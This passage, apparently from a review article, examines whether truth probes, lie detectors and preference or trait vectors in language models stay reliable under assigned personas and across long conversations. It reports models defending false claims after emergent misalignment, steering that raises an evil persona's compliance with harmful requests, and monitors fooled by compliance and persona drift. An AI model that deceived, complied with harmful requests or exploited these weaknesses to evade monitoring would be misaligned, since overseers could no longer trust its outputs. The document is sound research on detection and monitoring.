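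Sturgeon and colleagues also tested whether the models would defend a false claim. They put the claim in the model's own turn and replied that many experts disagree. The model fine-tuned as Darwin stayed in character but withdrew its claim about the aether, explaining that it was no physicist. A model with emergent misalignment repeated that Pol Pot's evacuation of cities was a reasonable decision. The persona-fine-tuned models defended 64.9% of the true statements their characters would have accepted, so the fine-tuning had not made them give way on everything.

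The fine-tuned personas tended to defend statements with higher probe scores more often. Models defended about 7% of statements that scored one standard deviation below the mean and 27% of those one standard deviation above it. Under emergent misalignment, this relationship disappeared within each category of claim. Those models defended false claims of every kind, including plain factual ones whose probe scores had hardly changed. Defending a claim is therefore weak evidence that a model has come to represent it as true.

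One acknowledged weakness of the study is that the probe may measure how plausible or likely a statement is, rather than whether it is true. Era-believed statements are plausible by design. After persona fine-tuning, their scores averaged 0.43 on Llama, compared with 0.86 for true statements from the same era. The fine-tuning had raised that average by only 0.05, so it must have been about 0.38 before the fine-tuning.

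The other weakness is that the original Llama probe did not transfer equally well from plain text to chat format at every layer. In chat format, it still ranked true statements above false ones at layer 56, with an AUROC of 0.92, but it fell to chance at layers 24 to 30. The layer 30 results, including the comparison of biographical facts, therefore deserve less weight than those from layer 56.

### When the prompt gives away the answer

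Von Klinski and colleagues assigned the models 15 personas to get falsehoods that the models themselves had produced. The personas come from the present day (a flat-earther, an astrologer), from fiction (a Party member from *1984*, a wizard from Harry Potter's world) and from the history of science (a phlogiston chemist, a medieval physician). Most of the system prompts are a single short sentence, such as "You are a staunch flat-earther," and none includes instructions on how to answer.

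Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered yes/no questions in a short sentence, once as the character and once as the default assistant. The researchers kept a question only if all three models gave the correct answer as the assistant and contradicted it as the character. This left 1,486 questions and 8,916 responses, two per model for each question.

A probe can do well on this dataset without detecting truth. Every true answer follows the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", and every false answer follows a persona prompt. Attention carries information from the prompt to all later tokens, so the model's state during the answer differs between the two groups whatever the answer contains. A probe that responds only to the presence of a persona prompt will therefore separate the true answers from the false ones. Several earlier probes were likely to do this, because instructions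 to be honest or dishonest also predicted the labels in their training data.

To remedy this, Von Klinski and colleagues held the prompt constant, a method they call *shared-persona prefill*. They took the two answers to each question and inserted each into the assistant's turn after the same persona prompt. For example, the flat-earther prompt precedes both "the Earth is a globe" and "the Earth is flat", so the two inputs differ only in the answer.

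They tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions. A logistic regression trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest fell from an AUROC of 0.862 to 0.438 on Llama. A probe from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), designed to work after the fact, fell further, from 0.901 to 0.328. To train it, Cooney and colleagues tell a model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. They ask which country a city is in, then ask "did you lie?", and train the probe on the model's state as it answers yes or no.

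By contrast, the score of a probe trained on true and false replies to the same context fell only from 0.906 to 0.901. The prompt never predicted the label in this probe's training data.

The scores might have fallen just because the inserted answers were ones the model would not have given. To check, von Klinski and colleagues put both answers after the assistant prompt instead. The "did you lie?" probe then scored 0.991 and the honest-or-dishonest probe 0.819, so inserting the answers was not the main cause of the lower scores.

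But besides changing the amount of information in the prompt, sharing the persona prompt makes the true answer break the role and become the less likely continuation. In the original dataset, true answers were more likely in 83% of pairs. A probe that tracked obedience or likelihood would therefore do well on the original data and badly under the shared prompt, even if it ignored the prompt.

### Likelihood, persona belief and compliance

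This is why von Klinski and colleagues built their three tests, which set truth against a rival concept. In the likelihood test, the model plays a quiz that awards a point for each wrong answer. After 16 rounds, the false answer is the likelier continuation in every test pair. The persona-belief test uses characters such as Nora, who privately holds a false view of a sum but need not express it. In the compliance test, only the wrong answer comes in the required brackets. Here are all the results for Llama, with the two persona conditions first:

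| What the probe was trained on | Separate prompts | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood test | Persona-belief test | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as assistant replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest or untruthful instructions, main axis of variation | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
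| Honest or dishonest instructions, logistic regression | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-plays with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to one context | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Yes or no to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
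| Yes or no to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe with forced-opposite examples | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The most common error was confusing compliance with truth. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5 on that test, meaning that they usually scored the obedient wrong answer as more truthful than the disobedient right one. The exception scored 0.956, but it ranked every pair the wrong way round on the persona-belief test.

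These weaknesses depend on the model as well as the probe's training data. The probe trained on replies to one context scored 0.032 for compliance on Llama and 0.989 on Gemma 3. It scored above 0.9 on both models under the shared persona prompt, so a probe that fails the compliance test doesn't always fail under a persona.

The training data for the new probe in the last row separates truth from obedience. It combines simple statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements with *forced-opposite* examples. In one such example, the system prompt reads "No matter the question, always answer with No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The data includes both possible replies, with "Yes" labelled honest and "No" labelled deceptive. The models assign more than 99% of the probability to the obedient, false reply, so the probe cannot use obedience or likelihood to predict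 the label. Adding these examples is a small-scale form of joint training across several kinds of truth.

The new probe's perfect scores on the three tests are unsurprising, since von Klinski and colleagues designed its training data with these confusions in mind. Its score of 0.976 under the shared persona prompt is stronger evidence, because the training data contained no personas.

They also added the changes one at a time. The probe trained on plain statements scored 0.607 when it read each answer's final token and 0.898 when it read the end-of-turn token, a formatting marker after the answer. Training it on statements in chat format did not help (0.885), but adding the forced-opposite examples raised the score to about 0.976. Most of the improvement under personas therefore came from the choice of token. In the compliance test, nearly all of the improvement came from the forced-opposite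 examples.

The new probe's average score under the shared prompt was 0.988 on Gemma 4 but 0.900 on Gemma 3, where it scored only 0.693 for the Harry Potter wizard. On all three models, its lowest score was for a fictional character. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that training text describes fictional worlds at such length that facts about them become entangled with facts about the real world.

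Passing all three tests doesn't guarantee that a probe will work under a persona. On Gemma 4, the "did you lie?" probe passed them and separated the original responses perfectly, but it scored only 0.171 under the shared persona prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues infer that there are further confounders they haven't identified.

Together, the two persona scores imply that the probe scored false answers given in character as more like lies than the assistant's true answers, and mostly scored true answers attributed to the character as more like lies still. One possible reason, not yet tested, is that the follow-up question goes to the character. A conspiracy theorist who has just said that the Moon landing was real has contradicted his own view, so for him that answer is the lie. If the labels followed the character's beliefs, the 0.171 would become 0.829. Nora's case might not reveal this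 effect, because her prompt mentions one private opinion and leaves her free to contradict it.

### Why the two verdicts differ

The new probe's results support Sturgeon and colleagues' main point about prompts. A fixed direction, fitted without any personas, still separated the facts from the character's errors, so the model must have kept that distinction in its internal state. The failures in the September study mostly reflect how well the earlier probes detected it.

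The speaker matters because a statement in the assistant's turn either follows the persona prompt or breaks it, so a probe that tracks compliance can go wrong. Sturgeon and colleagues put each statement in the user's turn, where the character only hears it and the statement does neither. Von Klinski and colleagues object that statements supplied by the user don't show whether the model would make them itself. In partial reply, Sturgeon and colleagues report that moving the statements to the assistant's turn did not significantly change their results, so the difference in speaker alone may not explain much in their case.

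The studies also compare different things. The protection gap compares two groups of false statements to show whether the character's beliefs have any influence. AUROC, used in the September study, measures how often a true statement outscores a false one. A probe could have a clear protection gap and still rank nearly every true statement above every false one.

The probe trained on plain statements is the closest match between the two sets of probes. On Llama it scored 0.628 with separate prompts and 0.607 with a shared one, so the persona prompt can't have been the main cause of its errors. Von Klinski and colleagues applied it at layer 18 to text in chat format. The probe from the June study also failed in chat format at layers 24 to 30, but worked at layer 56. Both results suggest that a plain-text probe needs to be tested in chat format before attributing its errors to the persona.

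The result also depends on which token is read, as the jump from 0.607 to 0.898 shows. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) used another position, the last token of the prompt, just before the model replies. They told models to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican and measured how relations between concepts changed, for example whether "liberal" lay closer to "good" or to "bad". In Llama 3.1 8B, the differences between the two personas were about twice as large at the last token as in an average over all the tokens after the system prompt.

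Kozlowski and colleagues also trained truth probes on uncontroversial statements from Wikipedia, with no persona. These probes mostly stayed accurate on similar statements under both political personas, but the persona changed their output on contested claims. For claims that liberals tend to endorse, the linear probe's median probability of truth was 86% with no system prompt, 98% under the liberal persona and well below 50% under the conservative persona.

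This effect is far larger than the protection gap. One likely reason is the kind of claim tested, since a model has learned one firm answer about the shape of the Earth but many conflicting ones about gun control or election fraud. Another is that the probe was applied at the token just before the reply, where the model's state contains information about what it is going to say. The readings often followed the model's behaviour. For example, Llama rarely denied climate change even under a conservative persona, and the probe rated many climate-denial claims as untrue. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether the persona changed what the model represents as true or the probe was partly reading the coming answer.

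A prompt can affect truth probes even when it assigns no persona. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that explicit instructions to judge whether a statement is correct change the geometry of the fitted probes and how well they generalize to other tasks. All of these persona tests are also short, and a truth direction can flip during a long conversation.

### Whether playing a part is lying

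A model asked to play a flat-earther is arguably not lying when it says the Earth is flat, just as an actor speaking his lines on stage is not lying. Cooney and colleagues define lying as making a false statement that the speaker believes, in that context, to be false. They note that everyday usage usually also requires an intention to deceive. They warn that a role-play prompt may lead the model to adopt the false belief sincerely, in which case its output would not be a lie under their definition. They therefore use their own prompted lies, some of which involve role-play, mainly to compare detectors with one another.

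Evidence from Sturgeon and colleagues suggests that a prompted character is mostly pretence, since the model still represents the character's mistakes as false. "Sincere belief" is therefore a poor description, but openly playing a character isn't deception either. In emergent misalignment, the representation itself has partly shifted. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that a model that contradicts itself across contexts isn't necessarily lying, and that a detector that assumes one fixed set of beliefs will make errors in such cases.

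Von Klinski and colleagues accept that their personas are not clear examples of deception. They argue that the personas' false answers should still count as lies for safety purposes, because the user reads the same false content either way. This argument is most persuasive when the user didn't choose the character. For example, a company may have written a system prompt that the user never sees, or the model may have drifted into another persona while talking to someone in distress, as Lu and colleagues have observed. The argument is weakest when a novelist has asked for a villain's speech, because a detector built on this definition would also flag the villain's false claims.

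The choice of definition also affects how to read the 0.328. The score is a plain failure if the goal is to catch false medical claims from a character the patient didn't ask for. It is hard to interpret as a measure of lying in Cooney and colleagues' sense, because the character may believe the answers labelled as lies and disbelieve the ones labelled as honest.

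## Testing trait and preference directions under an assigned persona

Unlike the reading from a truth direction, the reading from a trait or preference direction should change to match the character the model is playing.

Researchers test whether a trait or preference direction keeps its meaning under a persona either by reusing the default assistant's direction unchanged or by extracting it again under each persona and comparing the results.

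A *trait vector* is the difference between a model's mean activations on two sets of responses. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) describes the usual method. Researchers instruct the model to display a trait, such as sycophancy, and then to do the opposite, and they average the residual stream over all the tokens of each response instead of reading it at a single token. The method needs only a definition of the trait, so researchers can automate it, as the forum post *persona vectors monitoring and controlling character traits* points out. The prompts aren't strictly neutral, since an instruction to be sycophantic already changes the character, but the model is still responding as the assistant and not as an assigned persona such as a pirate or a schoolteacher.

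### From choices to a preference direction

The most detailed reuse experiment concerns preferences, which researchers can measure from a character's choices. Gilg and colleagues repeatedly asked two models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B, to choose between two tasks. The tasks included real requests to ChatGPT, everyday instructions, competition mathematics and harmful requests.

They converted the choices into a *utility* for each task with a Thurstonian model. In its standard form, this treats the appeal of each task as a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, so that

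$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's mean is 1 higher than B's and both spreads are 0.5, the model should choose A about 92% of the time. The fitted means are the utilities.

Next they showed the model one task at a time and trained a linear probe to predict the task's utility from the residual stream. For Gemma, they read the residual stream at the token that closes the user's turn. At layer 32, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.825 with the utilities of held-out tasks. The probe's weights are the *preference vector*.

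Because the assistant likes creative writing and dislikes fraud, such a probe might only be detecting the kind of task. As a control, Gilg and colleagues trained a second probe on the same utilities, using vectors from a separate text encoder, a model that represents what a text is about. The preference vector predicted choices better than this control, and by a wider margin on topics missing from the training data.

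### When the character changes

If the preference vector tracks evaluation and not content, the probe's score for a task should change when the character's tastes change. Gilg and colleagues wrote a ten-sentence biography and varied only the last sentence, which made the character either fascinated or bored by a subject. They measured how much the probe's score for each of 50 tasks changed between versions. The score for the task about that subject changed most in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

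A larger change came from an evil persona called Damien Kross, who enjoys suffering and finds constructive work disgusting. The researchers placed harmful and benign texts in the assistant's turn and read the probe at the end of that turn. On Gemma, the gap between harmful and benign texts was −4.52 for the default assistant and +1.15 for Kross. The gap did not reverse for the text-encoder probe under the same prompts.

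This reversal occurred only on Gemma and only in the assistant's turn. In the user's turn on both models, and in the assistant's turn on Qwen, the evil persona shrank the gap towards zero without reversing it. The Aura persona, an AI that believes it has experiences, also shrank the gap. Shrinkage alone is weak evidence that the probe follows the character's values, because a persona that doesn't favour harm can also produce it.

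The preference vector also separated true claims from false ones when the default assistant was speaking, although it was not trained to do so. On Gemma, the separation $d'$ was +1.9 for the assistant and −1.84 for a compulsive liar disgusted by accuracy. If the scores are normally distributed with equal variance, these values correspond to AUROCs of about 0.91 and 0.10. Someone who tested the vector only on the assistant could have mistaken it for a passable truth probe.

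### Predicting another character's choices

Predicting how a character ranks thousands of tasks is harder than tracking a reversal between two broad classes. Gilg and colleagues measured utilities on Gemma for the assistant and six other characters: Kross, Aura, a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian and a slacker. They chose the six to differ from one another and from the assistant.

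The assistant's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with Kross's, so a probe that still tracked the assistant's preferences would predict Kross's choices slightly worse than chance. When applied to the model's states while the model played Kross, the assistant's probe reached a correlation of +0.243 with Kross's utilities. The direction must therefore pick up something about Kross's own preferences, but not much, since this correlation accounts for only about 6% of the variation in his utilities.

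Kross was the hardest character to predict. Across all 42 ordered pairs of characters, the average correlation was about 0.44, and in every pair the probe did better than the training character's utilities alone. A probe's accuracy on the character it was trained on was a poor guide to its accuracy on the others. The slacker's probe was the most accurate on its own character and the least accurate on the rest, while the contrarian's probe showed the opposite pattern.

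The probes also remained biased towards the character they were trained on, and their predictions adjusted only partly to the character the model was playing. When Gilg and colleagues moved probes between the six non-assistant characters, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.674 with the *training* character's utilities, compared with 0.43 for the current character's.

Data from a single character may also not be enough to determine which direction will transfer to others. Gilg and colleagues trained their perpendicular probes one at a time, removing the latest probe's direction from the states and training the next probe on what was left. The second probe tracked other characters' preferences almost as well as the first. The third had an average correlation of about 0.50 for personas with positive preferences, but only about 0.16 for those that explicitly inverted the assistant's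 tastes.

Training a character into the weights gave mixed results. At the best layer for each character, the assistant's probe beat the utility baseline for all eleven characters trained into Llama 3.1 8B, including a misaligned one for which the correlation rose from −0.14 to 0.25. But on Qwen, the assistant's probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the utilities of a model fine-tuned into a sadist, and the sadist's probe had a correlation of 0.05 with the assistant's utilities. The two experiments differ in model size, architecture and training method, so we can't tell which of these caused the different results.

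In an earlier abstract, Gilg and colleagues called the preference representation "largely shared across personas". In their October 2026 version, they say only that some preference information transfers, which summarizes these numbers better.

### Steering whoever is speaking

Steering transferred better than prediction, at least on Gemma. When Gilg and colleagues repeated their two-task steering under each persona, still using the assistant's vector, the model's chance of choosing the steered task rose from about 0.05 to about 0.95. The vector could make Kross choose a helpful task over a harmful one.

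A further experiment suggests why steering works at layers 17 to 26, before the layer where the probe works best. The researchers ran the prompt with the two tasks in the opposite order, then copied the model's internal state at the token ending the user's turn into the original prompt. Copying at layers 28 to 34 reversed the model's choice more than half the time, but copying at layers up to 24 or from 35 onwards had almost no effect. They tentatively conclude that the model evaluates the tasks, then stores its choice at that token and later reads it back.

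When the model wrote freely instead of choosing, the same vector had different effects on different characters. A judge model rated how evil the replies were, on a scale where 1 is the lowest score:

| Measure on Gemma | Default assistant | Kross |
|---|---|---|
| Evilness with no steering | 1.02 | 3.14 |
| Evilness at strength +0.03 | 1.02 | 4.9 |
| Compliance with harmful requests at +0.03 | 45% | 95% |

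Gilg and colleagues conclude that the vector amplifies whichever persona is active, rather than always representing evil. A developer who tested it on the assistant and looked only for malice would have found none.

Part of the effect may come from the model refusing less often. Without steering, it sometimes refused to play Kross. When asked what makes a meaningful life, it replied that it was a harmless AI and spoke of empathy and learning. With steering, it praised betrayal and screams. The unsteered average of 3.14 could combine refusals of the role with thoroughly evil replies. The compliance figures don't settle this either, because the vector also made the default assistant more willing to answer harmful requests.

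The results also didn't carry over to the larger model, Qwen. Its probe predicted utilities better than Gemma's but moved choices by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 on Gemma. The Qwen test was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, but increasing the strength fortyfold didn't help.

Removing the direction from every token left 98–99% of Gemma's choices unchanged, even at the layer where steering worked best. Removing random directions left only 75–96% unchanged. A vector can steer a character's choices predictably even if those choices don't mainly depend on it, so removing a trait vector may not remove the trait.

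### Preference or compliance

The preference vector might instead track whether a task fits the persona prompt. Harmful tasks fit Kross's description, and proofs fit the mathematician's, so a direction that tracked this fit would produce many of the same results.

Gilg and colleagues argue against this partly from their steering results. If the vector meant "obey the persona prompt", adding it should push Kross towards the harmful task wherever they added it, but he chose whichever task they steered. Steering also worked when the persona prompt came in an earlier turn, with Kross's choices ranging from 0.10 to 0.90. These results rule out a general push towards obedience, but the vector could still mean "you are supposed to pick this task", which would also make the model pick whichever task received it.

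The conflicting prompts are more informative. One told the model that it loved cheese and found mathematics tedious, then offered a maths problem about cheese. The prompt doesn't specify how to weigh these preferences, so there is no single answer to comply with. Across 48 such conditions, changes in the probe's score and the model's choices had a correlation of 0.88. The probe also came from an assistant with no persona prompt to obey, although the assistant's preferences may reflect what its training rewarded.

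Some other evidence fits either interpretation. The prompts that reversed the truth reading on Gemma included a plain order to state the opposite of every claim, which has nothing to do with enjoyment. Gilg and colleagues accept that their evidence doesn't rule out every explanation based on following instructions. A clearer test would give a character a private taste and order it to choose against that taste. The Nora example similarly separates what a character privately believes from what it says.

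### Extracting the direction again

*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a 2026 workshop paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), used the other kind of test, extracting trait vectors again under personas assigned by prompts. The vectors depended materially on the persona. For example, the model represented assertiveness differently for different characters. These differences were consistent across traits and personas, and they corresponded to differences in behaviour under steering and in how well probes worked. The paper concludes that probes and steering vectors may degrade as a model moves away from its standard persona.

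That link to behaviour matters because a change in angle alone would prove little. Gilg and colleagues fitted a separate preference probe for each of their seven characters, and the cosine similarity between probes averaged only 0.09, with a maximum of 0.31. Yet these nearly perpendicular probes predicted the other characters' preferences moderately well. As Ying and colleagues showed for truth probes, plain cosine similarity can make two directions look more different than the scores they produce.

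The two studies are compatible because a trait can have a different best direction for each character while the assistant's direction still works to some extent for all of them. The studies also examined different things, since a preference vector comes from choices between tasks and a trait vector comes from how the model writes when told to show the trait.

Re-extraction requires the model to produce examples of the trait, which can be difficult in practice. Zeng and colleagues tried 53 traits on the default characters of two models. One of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, refused to write any evil responses, so there was nothing to average. A vector taken from a fine-tuned version of the model nevertheless worked in the original. A failed extraction under some persona may likewise mean only that the model wouldn't write examples of the trait in that character.

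The opposite problem arises when a character already shows the trait. Both models were resourceful and goal-oriented by default, and steering towards such traits barely increased them. Similarly, a sarcastic persona's ordinary replies might differ little from its deliberately sarcastic ones. The vector's length could then change even if the model represents sarcasm in the same way.

Zeng and colleagues also steered Qwen 3 8B with two trait vectors at once, for all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. For some pairs in which both traits were weak by default, the vectors interfered so much that the model expressed neither trait. This never happened when one of the traits was already part of the default character. An assigned persona usually adds traits the assistant lacks, so a vector that works well on the assistant could interfere with the persona in the same way. This is a conjecture, because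 the experiment used vectors rather than persona prompts.

### What personas share, layer by layer

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offer another way to see what characters have in common. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared SAE features in Gemma 3 4B when it answered as the assistant, played one of four personas (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog), or wrote a story. The work is exploratory. It used emotional messages and a small model, though it confirmed the main findings on Llama 3.1 8B.

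They collected features from the template tokens between turns and from the words "you" and "I". They then kept those that were common, differed between settings and had a consistent effect under steering. They counted a feature as present in a setting if its average strength there was at least half its highest average in any setting.

| Features in Gemma 3 4B | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
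| All features kept | 108 | 225 | 196 |
| Present for both assistant and personas | 30 | 44 | 24 |
| Present for both assistant and stories | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Tone, such as formal or childlike | 5 | 48 | 36 |
| Concepts, such as animals or teaching | 2 | 24 | 42 |

The comparisons between settings exclude features that are most active on "you", because the story prompts don't address anyone. Of the remaining features, the share present for both the assistant and the personas falls from about 30% at layer 9 to 21% and then 13%. These percentages understate the overlap, since the researchers had already discarded features that were about equally active everywhere.

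Some of the features that produce the assistant's typical behaviour, such as repeatedly offering help, stay active under personas, but almost none are active for story characters. Personas and stories also activate features that make the writing vivid and immersive. One of these was active in about 4% of samples from the assistant, 45% from the English teacher, whose manner is closest to the assistant's, and at least 97% from each of three other personas. Danilov and colleagues suggest that such features are related to drift along the Assistant Axis, the direction Lu and colleagues identified.

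Choosing a layer therefore involves a trade-off. The characters have the most in common at layer 9, but that layer has few features for tone. Most of the features a trait vector would need appear at layers where the characters have begun to diverge.

Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, also found the largest differences late in the network. They gave three models first-person statements expressing different personalities, ethical theories or political views, and the models' internal states separated clearly only in the final third of the layers. The models were reading these statements, not playing the people who made them, so this is indirect evidence about assigned personas.

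Some simple algebra shows which kind of difference would damage a direction. Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, divides the model's state under persona $X$ and task $Y$ into a baseline state $h_0$, a persona effect, a task effect and an interaction $I$:

$$h_{XY} = h_0 + \Delta_X + \Delta_Y + I_{XY}.$$

Now compare the scores of two tasks, $Y$ and $Z$, along a direction $w$ under the same persona:

$$w^\top(h_{XY} - h_{XZ}) = w^\top(\Delta_Y - \Delta_Z) + w^\top(I_{XY} - I_{XZ}).$$

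The persona effect $\Delta_X$ cancels, so a persona that only adds its own vector to every state can't change the order of the tasks, though it can make a fixed threshold useless. Any reordering, including Kross's preference for harm, must come from the interaction.

Xu measured how much the interaction matters by replacing the true state at the template's last token with the sum of the other three terms. In Gemma 2 2B, this hardly changed the model's next ten predictions at layer 6 (median KL divergence 0.0004), but it changed them more at layer 14 (0.37) and layer 18 (1.37). Persona and task therefore combine almost additively in the early layers and less so later. The test measures the effect on the model's predictions as a whole, so the interaction could affect a particular direction more or less than these figures suggest.

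Subtracting the persona effect also doesn't make the model respond as the assistant again. When Xu subtracted it at the same position at layer 14, words typical of the persona still appeared in 15 of 24 replies, compared with 16 with no intervention and one when the prompt contained no persona. The model can still attend to the persona text elsewhere in the prompt.

Gilg and colleagues found that in Gemma 3 27B, the average correlation between predicted and actual preferences across characters stayed near 0.44 from layer 25 to layer 53, even though the characters were more separated in later layers. A particular direction may therefore stay about as useful while characters diverge in many other respects.

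### Reusing a trait vector

"Partly shared" means that a trait vector from the default assistant is a reasonable starting point, but its calibration does not carry over to the persona. A score that indicates strong sycophancy in the assistant may be ordinary for a flattering courtier. Because a probe can be biased towards the character it was originally fitted to, a monitor could also keep predicting the assistant's behaviour when the persona behaves differently. A useful baseline is therefore to assume that the persona behaves like the assistant, since a probe that does no better than this provides no information about the persona.

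Training on more personas helps more than accuracy on one persona would suggest. When Gilg and colleagues trained on four personas instead of one, keeping the total at 2,000 tasks, the average correlation on held-out personas rose from 0.49 to 0.71. Mahadik and Skapars pursue a related idea with probes built from persona vectors.

Steering tests should measure how the vector changes the persona's behaviour. A vector meant to make an assistant more enthusiastic could make a model playing a con artist more enthusiastic about the con, and tests on the assistant alone wouldn't reveal this.

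## Following a direction through a conversation

A persona prompt sets the character before the first question, but the character can also change from one message to the next, so a direction that works at the first turn may not work at the tenth. Most of the evidence comes from two papers from January 2026. Lampinen and colleagues followed a factuality direction through conversations in which a model ends up making strange claims, and Lu and colleagues developed a measure of how far a model has moved from the default assistant.

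Attention carries a lot of information from earlier messages into later ones. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) count 64,000 connections to earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers, behind a single prediction at token 101 in Llama 3 70B. A probe used late in a conversation therefore reads a state that contains information from much more than the sentence being probed.

### The same questions at every turn

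To compare different points of a conversation, Lampinen and colleagues needed a set of questions with as many correct "yes" answers as "no" answers. They had a language model write yes/no questions and then rewrite each one to reverse the correct answer, and they removed ambiguous ones by hand. Their *generic* questions cover basic science, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and the model's identity, such as whether it is a large language model. Their *context-relevant* questions are about the subject of a particular conversation.

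At a given turn, the researchers add a question as the user's message and "Yes" or "No" as the model's reply, then read the residual stream at that one-word answer. They do this with both answers to every question, which shows how the model represents answers it would not have given. The probe is a logistic regression trained on 90% of the generic questions. They chose the layer that performed best on the other 10%, also counting performance inside the later conversations. That choice favours a direction that stays reliable on generic questions, but the main results looked similar at every layer from about layer 24, where factuality first became readable.

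### Opposite day

The opposite-day test, which reversed the first factuality direction, used a three-turn script. The user announces that today is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model plays along by denying that it is opposite day. The user then asks two questions, and the model gives inverted answers to both. In one, it claims that the Earth is a million times larger than the Sun.

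The gap between true and false answers shrank after the announcement and reversed over the next two turns. A direction for ethics, fitted on yes/no questions about right and wrong, reversed as well. Both reversals also appeared in Qwen 3 14B, though less clearly, probably because that model made more mistakes to begin with.

That first direction may only have tracked the expected answer, so Lampinen and colleagues fitted a more robust one for their later experiments on reading factuality. They trained it on each generic question twice, once with no preceding text and once after the opposite-day script, using factually correct labels both times.

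### When the question is what the conversation is about

They then replayed two conversations to Gemma 3 27B as though Gemma had written the model's replies. One was part of a published conversation with another model about whether that model was conscious. The other was a role-play in which the model explains the power of chakras, the body's energy centres in Indian spiritual traditions, and eventually describes itself as a god.

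The margin between true and false answers stayed roughly the same on generic questions, but on questions about the conversation's topic it fell below zero in both conversations, meaning that false answers scored as more factual than true ones. In the consciousness conversation, the scores of all answers also dropped somewhat, which would make a fixed threshold unreliable even without the reversal. The original direction, fitted without the opposite-day examples, gave similar results, so adding those examples made little difference here.

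Gemma's own answers changed along with the readings. The table gives the percentage that matched the researchers' labels:

| Questions | No preceding text | After opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakra role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
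| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

"Yes" and "no" are right equally often, so a model that had just become agreeable would still score about 50%. The 0% means that Gemma contradicted the label on every chakra question, whether the label was "yes" or "no". Accuracy holds up best on facts unrelated to the conversation. The identity questions count as generic, but accuracy on them fell to 63.3% after a role-play in which the model calls itself a god.

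The consciousness figures warrant more caution than the chakra ones because nobody has settled whether a language model has subjective experiences. For those questions, "non-factual" means only that an answer differs from the researchers' label. Lampinen and colleagues used the chakra role-play partly because its questions are less ambiguous.

In these two conversations, the direction broadly reversed where the answers reversed and held where the answers held. It more plausibly tracks what the speaker believes than what the model is about to say, because the opposite-day training required it to follow the facts while the model was answering falsely. Someone playing opposite day still knows that the Earth is smaller than the Sun, whereas the self-described god gives no sign of pretending. The readings on general facts also fit this interpretation. They held, as they should if a believer in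 chakras agrees with everyone else about sound in a vacuum, whereas a simple inversion would have reversed them too.

### What the variations rule out

In a replayed script, another author has written Gemma's replies, which might disturb its internal states unnaturally. Lampinen and colleagues therefore repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies, adjusting the user's messages only where they had to. The topic questions flipped in much the same way as in the replayed script. This fits with how attention works, since Beckmann and Butlin point out that the model passes text through the same weights whether it is writing or reading.

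In a scripted argument between two copies of a language model, one maintained that they were conscious and the other denied it. After a few turns, the readings swung back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. If the long conversation had gradually persuaded the model, the readings would have shifted one way and stayed there. Lampinen and colleagues take the swings as a sign of role-play, not of a change in what the model knows.

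Strange content alone isn't enough either. In two other conversations, the user asked for a science-fiction story and the model wrote one. A story about a civilization inside the Sun barely moved the readings. A story about a conscious language model with Gemma's name moved them somewhat more, but still much less than the earlier conversations had. The readings seem to depend on whether the model has made the claims in its own voice, although two stories are weak evidence for a general rule.

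A later exchange can also partly undo the reversal. At the end of the chakra role-play, the researchers added an exchange in which the user reveals that this was an evaluation and asks for a review, and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin on chakra questions moved a long way back towards the correct side but didn't become positive. The same exchange unexpectedly weakened the margin on generic questions, though Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly. A monitor using this margin would have become less reliable on ordinary facts, while the model's answers showed little sign of a problem.

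Smaller models were less affected. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed weaker flips, and the 4-billion version showed little reliable change. That could be an effect of size, or the smallest model may make less use of the earlier conversation.

Finding directions without labels didn't help. Lampinen and colleagues ran contrast-consistent search, the method of Burns and colleagues, 100 times and kept the 70 directions that classified at least 90% of generic questions correctly with no preceding text. After a long conversation, many of these did worse than chance even on generic questions, where the supervised direction had still worked.

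The study covers few conversations and few concepts, because each conversation needs its own set of questions. Its readings come after the answer, so they can't show that the direction caused the answer. The mechanism behind the flips is also unknown. Asking a question may change the role the model is playing, so the reading may not describe the model's state before the question.

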